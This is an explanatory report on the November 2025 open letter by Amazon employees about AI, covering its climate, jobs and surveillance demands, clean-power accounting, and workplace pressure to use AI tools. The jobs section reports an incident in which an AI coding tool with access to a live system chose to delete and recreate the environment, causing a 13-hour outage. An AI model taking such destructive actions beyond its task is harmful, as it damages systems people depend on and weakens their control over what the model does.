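# The November 2025 open letter on AI by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

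## The letter, the group behind it and the people who signed

On 26 November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees published an open letter to the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and its senior leadership group, which Amazon calls the "S-team". They objected to how fast and on what terms Amazon was building and using artificial intelligence, and asked for clean power for data centers, a say for employees in how the company uses AI, and an end to AI work for violence, surveillance and deportation. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), a group of current and former Amazon staff, wrote the letter and had been collecting signatures since October.

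Amazon both uses and sells AI. Its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the data centers where Amazon and its customers, including governments, train and operate AI systems. There are more than 900 of these centers in over 50 countries, according to Rosner-Uddin's *موظفو «أمازون» يواجهون سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a Financial Times report that appeared in Arabic. The letter came out about a month after Amazon announced it would cut around 14,000 corporate jobs, roughly 4% of its corporate workforce of 350,000, as Paoli reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (2025).

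### AECJ before the letter

AECJ began in late 2018, when Amazon had no comprehensive climate plan and did not publish its carbon footprint. According to AECJ's *Who We Are*, tech workers who held Amazon shares filed a shareholder resolution asking for a plan. Amazon answered with "Shipment Zero" (which it later cancelled), its first climate commitment with a date, and asked the employees to withdraw their resolution. They refused, and the resolution failed after the board opposed it.

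In April 2019, Amazon employees published an open letter asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to cut the company's emissions, give up fossil fuels and stop helping oil companies find new deposits. The letter passed 5,000 signatures within about a day, according to Youn's *Thousands of Amazon employees call on CEO Jeff Bezos to tackle climate* (2019). It ended with more than 8,700. AECJ then called a walkout for 20 September 2019, as part of that day's Global Climate Strike, and about 1,700 employees pledged to join.

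On 19 September Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a commitment, open to other companies, to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Amazon published its carbon footprint for the first time and ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans.

AECJ writes on its home page, "We won the Climate Pledge when thousands of us walked out", but Bezos announced the Pledge the day before the walkout. The prospect of the walkout could have moved him, and the evidence for that is decent. Employees had spent most of a year asking for a company-wide plan and for emissions data, and Amazon produced both on the eve of a protest that Connecticut Public (2019) expected to draw more than 1,500 corporate workers. Reporters at the time made the same connection. Scientific American's *Amazon Workers Win Climate Dispute, But It Is “Not Enough”* says the employees "triggered" the company's action.

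The date has another possible explanation. Amazon launched the Pledge just before the UN Secretary-General's Climate Action Summit (IISD, 2019), and a company with a climate announcement to make would have chosen that week anyway. Bezos had also recruited Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, as a co-founder (Digital Commerce 360, 2019). Recruiting her and ordering 100,000 vans probably took longer than a few weeks, but AECJ had been pressing Amazon for longer than that too, so it could still have influenced the Pledge. The campaign most likely made Amazon act sooner, or go further, than it otherwise would have. How much is a guess, because Amazon did not mention the employees when it announced the Pledge. The employees did not get everything they asked for. Amazon kept its oil and gas customers, and the 2025 letter repeated the demand to drop custom work for them.

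The next dispute was over whether employees could speak publicly about the company. In January 2020 AECJ said that Amazon had sent its members letters threatening to fire them if they kept talking to the press. Ortutay's *Hundreds of Amazon workers challenge company on climate practices despite risk to* (2020) reports that more than 300 employees responded by publicly criticizing the company under their names and job titles; Fortune (2020) gives the number as 357. Amazon's rules let employees talk about their own experience of work but required advance approval for public comment on its business, products or customers. The company replied that the policy was not new, applied to everyone and resembled those of other large firms, and that it would not let staff "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company".

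In April 2020 Amazon fired two of AECJ's leading organisers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, for what it described as repeated violations of internal policies. They took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right of US workers to organise. Amazon settled in September 2021, agreeing to pay their lost wages and to notify staff that it cannot fire workers for organising.

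AECJ's concerns later widened beyond climate. In May 2023, it and a group opposed to Amazon's return-to-office rule led a few hundred employees in a lunchtime walkout at the Seattle headquarters, according to Day and Soper (2023), in *‘Listen to your employees’*. Amazon was then making its deepest layoffs to date, so the group was concerned with jobs as well as climate well before the AI letter. It turned to AI in 2024. In AECJ's *Campaigns* (2026), the organisers recall that they were unsure at first whether AI was "all hype", but were alarmed by the threat to climate progress. They soon concluded that the rollout also carried huge social risks, including broad threats to jobs and Amazon's support for deportation and for oil and gas development. Rosner-Uddin reported that by November 2026 the group had over 1,000 members and relied on donations.

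### Three charges and three demands

The signers of the 2025 letter, which AECJ published, describe themselves as "the workers who develop, train, and use AI" and believe this gives them a responsibility to intervene. They then make three charges against the company.

The signers accuse Amazon of casting aside its climate goals to build AI. Amazon's emissions have risen since 2019 despite its Climate Pledge, and the signers say the AI race is taking the company further from that pledge. They expect new data centers to use water in drought-stressed regions and to push utilities into keeping coal plants open or building gas plants. They also accuse Amazon of killing a bill that would have required clean energy for its data centers.

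The signers accuse Amazon of forcing staff to use AI while it invests in a future "where it's easier to discard us". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that he expected to employ fewer people as AI tools and agents spread, and that the remaining jobs would be more exciting. The signers instead report higher output targets, shorter deadlines, orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and little money for career advancement. They write that warehouse and delivery workers have suffered most from the faster pace and the surveillance.

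The last charge is that Amazon is helping to build "a more militarized surveillance state with fewer protections for ordinary people". The signers cite lobbying against state regulation of AI, discounted cloud services for the Trump administration, contracts with military, police and immigration customers, the Ring doorbell camera, and Bezos's growing control over The Washington Post, which he owns. They fear that together these transfer power to "an increasingly authoritarian government" and a few companies.

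The demands follow under three slogans:

1. "No AI with dirty energy": Amazon should publish a plan to run all its data centers around the clock on additional, local renewable power, to stop building custom AI that helps oil and gas companies drill, and to show in detail how it will meet its climate commitments.
2. "No AI without employee voices": working groups of non-managers should have "significant ownership" over whether and how their parts of the company use AI, over AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes, and over ways to limit side effects such as environmental harm.
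3. "No AI for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation": Amazon should not help to surveil civilians in Gaza, work with AI companies that specialise in drone warfare, or support mass deportation.

The demands are narrower than the charges. The signers did not ask Amazon to stop lobbying on AI law, drop its legal attack on the National Labor Relations Board (which they also complain of) or change anything at The Washington Post. The demands also differ considerably in precision. An engineer could check whether a data center runs on additional local renewable power at every hour. The passage on violence and surveillance lists three kinds of work that Amazon "should not need" to do, but it doesn't define surveillance or give a test for which customers or contracts would have to go.

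The letter does not reject AI. The signers object to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach", and AECJ gives the campaign the heading "responsible rollout". They say they want the promised gains from AI to give people more time to rest, create and be with family and friends. The letter's strictest wording is in its demand for employee voices, which would let working groups decide "how or if" their own organisations use AI. Such a group could refuse AI for its own organisation, but not for Amazon as a whole.

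### How a letter could force a response

AECJ had to explain to nervous colleagues why an open letter, which binds nobody, was worth the risk. In the questions and answers below the letter, it describes three ways signatures might lead to change. First, a well-researched letter would add neglected points to a public conversation about AI that the organisers thought lacked realism. Second, if enough employees signed and enough of the public noticed, that "may force Amazon leadership to respond in some way". Third, tech workers at Amazon and elsewhere would learn that they had a voice and would talk to one another more.

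The organisers also thought the timing was right. They cited an MIT study that, in their summary, found 95% of corporate AI purchases had failed to raise profits, and said an AI bubble might be about to deflate. For Amazon, that argument has since weakened. By the company's figures, AWS sales grew 20% year on year in the quarter before the letter and 37% in the second quarter of 2026. Regardless of what AWS's customers were earning from AI, Amazon's leaders had less commercial reason to slow down than a year earlier.

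AECJ's list of precedents includes nurses who won an oversight committee on AI at Kaiser Permanente and at hospitals of the University of Southern California, and film and television writers and actors who won limits on generative AI in their contracts. These workers had unions that bargain with employers, and the writers and actors also went on strike. AECJ does not negotiate contracts for Amazon's corporate staff. The only precedent on the list that resembles its own method is an open letter by workers at the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, and the result AECJ reports for it is press coverage.

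Amazon responded within a week, which met the plan's modest aim of a response "in some way", but it did not take up any of the demands. Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesperson, told Paoli that the claim about abandoned climate commitments was "categorically false and ignores the facts". On AI-related job cuts, he referred Fortune magazine to a memo that Amazon had already sent to staff.

### Who signed

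Employees signed through an online form that asked for contact details. AECJ used these to confirm that signers worked at Amazon and promised not to share them with the company. It also promised never to publish names, and to publish job titles and departments only after at least 1,000 people had signed, so that no early signer would stand out on a short list. The organisers told hesitant colleagues, "We understand why you're scared because we are too". Several hundred employees had defied the company under their own names in 2020, but the organisers planned the 2025 campaign on the assumption that most people would not.

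People outside Amazon could sign AECJ's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, a separate statement supporting the employees' letter. These solidarity signers included teachers, nurses, librarians, baristas and students, as well as staff of Google, Microsoft and Meta. In *Amazon Employees Warn of AI Expansion Risks to Jobs, Climate, and Democracy* (2025), the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes them too narrowly as thousands of people from other tech firms.

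Just after publication, AECJ counted 1,039 employee signers and 2,436 solidarity signers from outside Amazon. By November 2026, the totals were 1,235 and 4,034, an increase of less than a fifth for employees and about two thirds for outside supporters. Most of the employees who signed had done so before the letter became news.

The 1,235 signers were about 0.08% of the 1,578,000 employees Amazon reported for the third quarter of 2025 (the 1.53 million in some press coverage is a figure from mid-2024). If they were all corporate staff, the people AECJ mainly organises, they would be about 0.35% of that group of 350,000, but the actual share is lower because many signers work in warehouses, shops and vans. The 2019 climate letter drew seven times as many signatures from a smaller workforce.

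The range of jobs among the signers is more impressive than their number. Software engineers of every grade make up the largest group, but the list runs from pickers, packers and a Whole Foods cashier to principal engineers. The November 2026 list includes three directors who were not on the first one. Some signers work on the things the letter criticises: research scientists and engineers in the AGI group (which builds Amazon's own AI models), engineers at Ring, staff of AWS's public-sector business, and some sustainability specialists. They know more than most people about what Amazon is doing, so their signatures are some evidence that staff close to the work share the worries, though not that the AGI group or the sustainability teams as a whole do.

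Some signers are not legally Amazon employees. Several drivers list a delivery contractor as their employer, and Amazon excludes contractors from its headcount. Excluding them from the letter's total as well would lower the percentages slightly.

These figures can't show how much of Amazon's workforce agrees or disagrees with the letter. The signers chose themselves, and AECJ reached them through its own networks. By late 2026 the group had more than 1,000 members, nearly as many as there were names on the list. Employees who fully agreed with the letter also had good reasons not to sign, given what happened in 2020. Anonymity made signing less risky, but outsiders can't match many of the entries to a person, because they give only a grade such as "SDE II", a mid-level software engineer, and no department. The count therefore depends on AECJ's word that it checked. Glasser, in the statement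 that Paoli quotes, disputed the climate charge but not the number of signatures.

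## Clean power for data centers

In the letter's first demand, AECJ calls on Amazon to power every data center around the clock with additional, local renewable energy, end custom AI for oil and gas drilling, and provide a detailed path to meeting its climate commitments. AECJ set no deadline for any of these.

Amazon says it already matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. The signers say its data centers will keep coal plants open and lead to new gas plants. Both can be true because Amazon's match is based on annual totals, which don't show which power plants are running when its data centers use electricity.

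### Amazon's case

When the letter came out, Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told Paoli that the company was supporting two advanced nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable projects. In its 2025 sustainability report, published in July 2026, Amazon counts 712 carbon-free projects in 30 countries, with a capacity of 42 gigawatts once all are running. It says it has been one of the largest corporate buyers of renewable energy for six years in a row. S&P Global (2026) found that Amazon had more than doubled its large-scale clean capacity in three years. Long-term contracts with a buyer this large help developers borrow the money to build.

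Amazon has also turned to nuclear power, which generates electricity day and night. It has invested in X-energy, a developer of small reactors, aiming to bring 5 gigawatts of new nuclear power to the US grid by 2039. Under a separate contract, Talen Energy will supply Amazon with 1,900 megawatts (MW) from an existing plant through 2042. Neither source would count towards the letter's demand as written, since "renewable" normally excludes nuclear.

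Amazon's data centers are efficient. They draw 1.14 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with an average of 1.25 for public clouds and 1.63 for companies that run their own servers. (Google's are more efficient still, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025*.) Amazon can therefore argue that its own emissions may rise while the world's fall, as customers move their computing out of less efficient buildings. This argument works well for ordinary cloud services but is weaker for AI, because much AI computing is new rather than moved from elsewhere.

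Amazon has kept its goal of net-zero emissions by 2040. It says it expected emissions to rise for a time before falling, and points out that emissions per dollar of revenue dropped 38% between 2019 and 2025. That measure rose 3% in 2025, though.

### Matching over a year and matching by the hour

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW and so uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Its owner signs a contract with a 300 MW solar farm that produces the same amount by running at full power for eight hours a day.

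| | 8 sunny hours | 16 other hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center uses | 800 MWh | 1,600 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Solar farm makes | 2,400 MWh | 0 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Use covered in the same hour | 800 MWh | 0 MWh | 800 MWh |

The match is 100% over the day, and also over the year if every day is the same, but it is only 33% hour by hour. The farm sends a surplus of 1,600 MWh to the grid at midday, and the data center draws 1,600 MWh in the evening and at night from whichever plants are running, which on many grids means gas or coal. A company that reports annual matching can truthfully claim 100%, even though two thirds of the data center's power came from the general grid.

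Amazon's actual portfolio is less lopsided than this, with 109 wind farms as well as 264 large solar farms. But only 15 of its solar projects, with 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, have batteries that can store midday power for the evening.

Amazon also calculates its "100%" more loosely than in the example. According to a note at the end of its report, the company adds the output of the projects it has enabled to the renewable energy already in the grids where it operates, then divides the sum by its total use. Amazon therefore counts some renewable power that would exist even if it had never bought any.

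Amazon's reported emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives two figures for emissions from the electricity Amazon bought in 2025. They were 3.74 million tonnes after counting Amazon's contracts and certificates for clean power, and 21.82 million tonnes, almost six times as much, based on the average emissions of the grids that supplied it. Amazon uses the lower figure in its total, as the current rules allow. With the higher one, its 2025 total would have been about 99 million tonnes instead of 81 million.

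### Why the signers ask for "additional" and "local"

The signers also want the energy to be "additional," meaning that it comes from plants that would not exist without the buyer. Hourly matching alone does not ensure this. A company could match every hour of its use with power from an old hydroelectric dam without increasing the supply of clean power, because the dam would have run anyway and its former customers would now get more of their power from gas.

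It is hard to judge whether Amazon's contract to buy nuclear power from Talen reduces emissions. *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026) cites it as a case of claiming existing power that may not reduce emissions. Amazon responds to such criticism by saying that long contracts give nuclear plants stable prices, which helps prevent closures. The contract preserves clean power if the plant would otherwise have closed, but if not, Amazon is taking clean power that others would have used.

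The word "local" in the letter rules out buying wind power on one grid to cover a data center on another. According to Amazon's report, AWS aims to buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity, but may buy it elsewhere when it decides this isn't feasible. The letter doesn't specify how close the power source must be to the data center.

### What hourly matching would achieve, and at what cost

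The research mostly supports the signers' combination of conditions. Riepin and Brown (2024), in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts*, modelled buyers who cover every hour of their electricity use with carbon-free power. They found that this significantly cut emissions across the electricity system, even as grids became cleaner.

The complaint about the reforms comes from a party to the dispute, but it quotes specific results from other studies. Langer, Bruninx and Bjørn found in 2024 that annual matching did not significantly cut emissions, because buyers chose the cheapest renewable projects, which developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching with new, local plants did cut emissions significantly. Ricks and colleagues modelled hydrogen production in 2023 and found that hourly matching without additional plants had no effect on emissions. These results make "additional"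 the most important word in the demand, but they come from models and depend on assumptions about what would have been built without the buyer.

Most of the cost of reaching 100% comes from the last few hours. In the example above, a battery that stored the whole midday surplus would carry the data center through one night. A cloudy week would require several times as much storage, and most of it would sit idle for the rest of the year. Reactors would make those hours easier to cover, but the signers insist on renewables. Google, which has pursued hourly matching for years, reached 66% in 2024, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). This suggests that Amazon could not reach 100% quickly, but it could publish its own hourly score and a target date for reaching 100%.

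### The dispute over the accounting rules

Most large companies count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards overseen by two nonprofits. Its rules for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, date from 2015 and allow annual matching. In October 2025, a month before the AECJ letter, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed requiring large companies to match by the hour, with power that could plausibly reach them.

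Amazon opposed making this compulsory. In April 2026 it joined 47 other companies, along with climate and energy groups, in a letter asking for the new requirements to be optional. According to ESG Today's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol*, the signatories argued that strict rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy, raise electricity prices and slow the shift away from fossil fuels. Amazon also co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that wants the rules to give more weight to how much carbon a purchase avoids. The idea is sound, because current rules treat every megawatt-hour as equal. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) points out that the effect of a megawatt-hour on emissions varies greatly with time and place. A solar farm on a coal-heavy grid can avoid more carbon than one next to a data center in a region that already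 has plenty of solar.

Others see self-interest. NewClimate Institute (2024), a climate research group, called the coalition's proposals "a loosening of the current rules". Matthew Brander, a University of Edinburgh researcher who helped draft the revision, told Insurance Journal (2026) that the existing rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. Michael Gillenwater, who was also in one of the Protocol's working groups, criticised the companies' letter but doubted that the proposed change would help the environment either.

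Gillenwater's doubt is reasonable because the Protocol's proposal did not require additional plants, but it doesn't apply to AECJ's demand, which does require them. The argument about discouraging buyers doesn't apply either. Patagonia, the clothing company, worried about whether its suppliers could cope, and an analyst at the nonprofit WattTime said the accounting burden would fall mostly on small firms. AECJ is asking one very large company to adopt hourly matching voluntarily. Amazon could do so and still oppose a rule that required it of everyone.

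The companies are winning the argument so far. The Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses, and only 22% of respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several reporting approaches that reflect different ideas of how companies can cut emissions (GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026)). That month Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) still gave 2027 as the expected date for the new standard, which would follow a second consultation.

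*New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. The initiative has left the matching itself optional for now.

### The letter's factual claims

The signers wrote that Amazon's annual emissions had grown "roughly 35%" since 2019, which was a fair claim. Amazon reported 51.17 million tonnes for 2019. *Amazon's carbon emissions jump as AI push tests company's climate pledge* (Halverson, 2025) gave 68.25 million for 2024, the latest figure available to the signers, which makes the rise 33%. Amazon has since revised the 2024 figure to 69.55 million, which makes it 36%. The figure for 2025 is 80.85 million tonnes, up 16% in one year and 58% since 2019.

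The long comparison mixes two methods, because Amazon recalculated its totals for 2022 onwards with an updated method but did not revise earlier years. The recalculation changed the 2023 and 2024 totals by less than 2%, so the change of method is unlikely to explain much of the 58% rise.

The signers also blamed AI for widening the gap between Amazon and its goal. Amazon doesn't publish a separate emissions figure for AI, but its 2025 breakdown suggests the same. Emissions from capital goods, the category for buildings, equipment and other long-lived purchases, rose 43% and made up nearly half of the year's increase. Emissions from purchased electricity rose 34%, and Amazon names data centers first among the causes. Emissions from its direct operations, mostly its own delivery network, rose only 2%. Clean electricity alone, even around the clock, would leave much of the problem in place,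 because producing the concrete, steel and chips in a data center also causes emissions.

The letter's figure of $150 billion for new data centers was already out of date. Paoli traces it to a March 2024 Bloomberg report about plans for the next 15 years, an average of $10 billion a year, but the letter omits the period. Amazon spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mainly on AWS, and forecasts put its 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion. Some of this spending is for warehouses and other things, but the letter still understated the build-out considerably.

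AECJ says Amazon "killed" a clean-energy bill but does not name it. The bill is almost certainly Oregon's House Bill 2816 of 2023, which would have required data centers and cryptocurrency miners to cut the emissions from their electricity in stages until 2040. The Washington Post reported at the time that Amazon had lobbied against it, and the bill failed. The reporting is good evidence that Amazon fought the bill, but it does not show that Amazon's lobbying caused the failure, since bills fail for more than one reason.

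Amazon reports that its data centers used 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 52% less than in 2021. At that rate, the 100 MW data center in the example would use about 288,000 litres a day. Amazon says its rate is seven times better than the industry average, and that it is 75% of the way to returning more water to communities than its data centers use. These figures are worldwide, but the signers' complaint is about drought-stressed places, where data centers can strain local supplies even if the average is low. Total use can also grow if Amazon adds data centers faster than it cuts water use per kilowatt-hour.

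**Oil and gas.** Amazon sells computing to oil companies. Bezos defended the business when he launched the Climate Pledge in 2019, arguing that energy companies need good tools for the transition. It is hard to establish how much extra oil companies produce because of these tools, and AECJ offers no estimate. Emissions from burning that oil don't appear in Amazon's footprint, which covers its own operations, its purchases and the products it sells. Amazon could therefore report net zero while still helping its customers drill, which is why the signers made this a separate part of the demand.

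### The gas plant in Pecos County

In August 2026 Amazon confirmed plans for a data center campus on more than 8,000 acres in Pecos County, West Texas. A new gas plant of up to 7.65 gigawatts would power the campus (Webb, 2026, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*). The plant could become the largest single source of greenhouse gases in the country.

Amazon did not start the project. A developer, Pacifico GW LLC, applied for the air permit. The *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the Texas environmental regulator (TCEQ), describes a plant that would serve an on-site data center and have no connection to the public grid. San Antonio Current, citing the climate newsletter Distilled, reported that Amazon had bought the land and acquired the permits. Amazon's statement refers only to "new on-site generation", for which it will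 pay the full cost, and does not specify who will own and run the turbines. If Amazon runs them, their emissions count as its direct emissions, which it can't cancel out with renewable electricity certificates.

The application lists greenhouse gas emissions of 33.2 million US tons a year, or about 30 million metric tonnes. This is a permitted maximum, roughly what the plant would emit if all 7.65 gigawatts ran continuously. Techstrong IT notes that actual emissions could be substantially lower. A plant without grid backup needs spare turbines, which are idle most of the time. Half the maximum would still equal almost a fifth of Amazon's reported footprint for 2025.

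Margaret Callahan, an Amazon spokesperson, said the campus would not raise electricity costs for Texas families and would move to grid power when a connection became available. She added that Amazon was exploring solar power and batteries on the site. The company also said it had enabled 10 gigawatts of carbon-free projects in Texas since 2010. Luke Metzger of the campaign group Environment Texas replied that the Texas grid already has growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries, and that data centers that build their own gas plants give that up for speed.

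The plant would be new, local and available around the clock, as the signers asked, but it would burn gas. That fits badly with Amazon's claim to be growing "as sustainably as possible". The signers had predicted that data centers would push utilities into building gas plants, but the Pecos County plant would supply data centers directly, without a utility.

### What Amazon has changed since the letter

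Amazon has not met any of the three parts. It has not committed to matching its electricity use with clean power hour by hour, and the Pecos campus moves it further from meeting the first part. It has not said that it will stop building AI for oil and gas drilling.

On the third part of the demand, Amazon has published more data but no path to its 2040 goal. Its 2025 report restates the goal and includes a strategy in five areas and detailed emissions tables. The report's list of goals contains no target for total emissions in any year before 2040, so nobody can tell whether 81 million tonnes is on course. Amazon does move towards the signers' position by saying that it will in future report the percentage of carbon-free energy used to power its operations. Outsiders could use that figure to check the first part of the demand if Amazon calculates it by the hour and by region, but a figure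 based on annual totals would add little to the old one.

AWS also promised in 2026 to spend more than $1 billion on the communities that host its data centers, and to end non-disclosure agreements with local officials. The signers had not asked for either. Ending the agreements may still help their cause, since residents and councils can more easily learn what will power a data center before they approve it.

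## Jobs, pressure to use AI and a say for employees

Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs a month before the letter and another 16,000 two months after it. The signers feared that AI was making them easier to replace, and asked for groups of non-managers to have a say in decisions about AI and related layoffs. Amazon denies that AI drove the cuts and says it doesn't make anyone use AI tools.

### Pressure to use the tools

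The signers complained of higher output targets and shorter deadlines but gave no figures. Most of the detail comes from a handful of employees who later talked to reporters. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* repeats one engineer's statement to the Guardian that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools" and that the tools did not make up the difference. She was one of three employees who spoke to the newspaper.

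*Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, a Guardian report from March (Bansal, 2026), draws on anonymous interviews with more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees. A developer, called Dina in the report, said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, often wrote faulty code that she then had to fix or discard. Amazon laid her off a few days after the interview. A supply chain engineer found AI tools useful in about one in three attempts. Another engineer heard that an AI agent had saved a teammate a week of work, but then found dozens of comments from colleagues in the code review, pointing out basic problems.

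These employees also described how Amazon tracks their use of AI. Managers have a dashboard that shows which tools their staff use and how often, and some aim to have at least 80% of their team using AI every week. One senior engineer told his team that he checked the figures daily. The promotion form now includes a question about how the candidate has used AI.

Amazon does not dispute that the dashboards exist. Montana MacLachlan, a spokesperson, told Bansal that the company wants to know which tools its teams use and whether those tools work well. She said that Amazon does not mandate AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations, and that the "vast majority" of teams report getting a lot of value from the tools.

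Both accounts can be accurate. Amazon may have no company-wide rule, but an employee who has just seen two rounds of layoffs will probably treat a manager's 80% goal as an order. The letter's word "forcing" is too strong for Amazon as a whole but fair for some teams. Nobody outside the company knows how many, because Amazon hasn't published the results of its staff surveys.

A usage target also rewards employees for using AI whether or not it helps. By May 2026 some employees were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their recorded use, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and "tokenmaxxing" means using as many as possible.) Six months earlier, the letter's signers had complained of orders to build AI tools for "wasteful use cases". If tokenmaxxing is common, Amazon's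 adoption figures overstate how useful its staff find AI.

The signers say that warehouse and delivery staff have suffered most from faster work and surveillance. The evidence about the pace of work is stronger than the evidence that AI contributes to it. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon said the report was factually wrong and used outdated evidence. But warehouse scanners were timing workers long before generative AI, so this complaint is about an older style of management. One software engineer told Bansal that colleagues think the monitoring of office staff was brought over from the warehouses. Georgetown Law's *Whole Worker Surveillance* looked for the same spread in Amazon's grocery stores, using surveys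 and interviews with Whole Foods workers between 2024 and 2026 about how monitoring technology affected their working day.

### Whether the tools save work

In August 2024 Jassy wrote that Amazon's coding assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years of work by upgrading old Java programs. That is the company's own estimate, for a task that suits the assistant unusually well. The upgrades are repetitive and engineers can test whether the program still runs, so we can infer little from the estimate about Dina's job.

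Other evidence from early 2026 was less favorable. In December 2025, engineers let an AI tool make changes to a live system, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed an employee, not AI, and said the incident affected a single service in parts of mainland China. Its explanation doesn't rule out the tool as a cause, since the tool used the power somebody had given it to delete the system. Several engineers also told the newspaper that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputed.

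ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, studied 164,000 workers at many employers, according to Fortune (2026). After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell 9%. This fits the complaint that AI creates "more work for everyone". But comparing the same people before and after adoption can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at their firms, and these figures measure time rather than output.

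Coding agents improved greatly during 2026, and by the end of the year the best could often do, without help, work that would take an experienced engineer a day or longer. An engineer who got one useful result in three attempts in early 2026 would probably do much better now. That weakens the signers' claim that the tools don't justify higher targets, but makes their fear for their jobs more reasonable. Better tools don't resolve the objections to tracking, or the concerns of the early-career engineer who told Bansal that handing her work to AI was slowing her learning and that writing out procedures for it felt like training her replacement.

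### Why Amazon cut 30,000 jobs

Jassy told staff in a June 2025 memo that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's total corporate workforce over the next few years. In a letter to Jassy about the layoffs, Gallego (2025), a US senator from Arizona, quoted the memo's prediction that Amazon would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today". He left out the rest of the sentence, in which Jassy also expected to need more people for other types of jobs. Gallego's office complained that Amazon had made no commitment to invest in keeping or retraining the people affected.

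Amazon announced the first 14,000 job cuts that October. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed fewer layers and more ownership to move quickly. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about money and "not even really AI-driven, not right now". He attributed them to culture, saying the company had grown too many layers. Amazon gave similar reasons for the 16,000 cuts of January 2026, which Carrier Management describes as an effort to remove bureaucracy and "increase ownership". The two rounds together cut nearly 9% of the corporate workforce.

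AI had probably not yet taken over the work of those 30,000 people. Fortune (2025) judged in November that AI had yet to replace people at scale at Amazon or its peers. The workers' testimony supports this, since tools that fail two times in three can't do a laid-off colleague's job. Critics of the company therefore can't easily argue both that the tools save no time and that they have already made thousands of people redundant. But Amazon could have cut jobs because it expected AI to improve, and left the remaining staff to cover the gap until then. That would explain why a team was ordered to do twice as much work. A product manager whom Amazon laid off in January told Bansal that if a manager reports that AI has automated two hours of someone's job, the company needs to turn that into savings.

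Some companies may use AI as a pretext for cuts they wanted anyway, since "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". This explanation fits Amazon poorly, because Jassy played down AI's role. Amazon also cut 27,000 office jobs in 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much of anyone's work.

The remaining explanation is money. In the October announcement, Amazon said it was moving resources to its biggest bets, which Fortune takes to include the data centers it is building for AI. This is hard to reconcile with Jassy's remark that the cuts were not financially driven. But if each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year (a plausible assumption for corporate staff), the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the roughly $200 billion that Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The layoffs can't have paid for the data centers,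 though they could have made the spending a little easier to defend to shareholders.

Amazon said it had too many layers of management, which explains some of the cuts but not all. CNBC examined layoff filings in four states after the October round and found that engineers held almost 40% of more than 4,700 lost jobs. A high share is unsurprising because engineers are a large part of Amazon's corporate staff, but cutting engineers does not by itself remove layers of management. Most likely, Amazon wanted a leaner company anyway, and its leaders cut deeper because they expected AI to let fewer people do more. Amazon has not released any internal planning documents, which could show how much deeper they cut.

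### What the working groups would decide

In the wording that Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published, the groups of non-managers would have "significant ownership" over the use of AI, the goals of their part of Amazon, and "how or if" AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes happen.

"Ownership" is one of Amazon's official leadership principles, and staff use "owner" for the person who answers for a decision, so the word suggests more than a right to comment. If a department head wanted to freeze hiring because AI agents now handle most customer requests, a working group with real ownership could examine whether the agents do the job properly, ask for a trial, or refuse the freeze. The signers don't say what happens if the department head disagrees, or how employees would choose the group's members. The word "if" implies that the group could veto a decision, but "significant" implies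 that it would share the decision with others. Jeff Watkins, chief technology officer of the consultancy CreateFuture, told LeadDev that employees were moving "from general concerns to requests for formal structures", including a right to veto some uses of AI.

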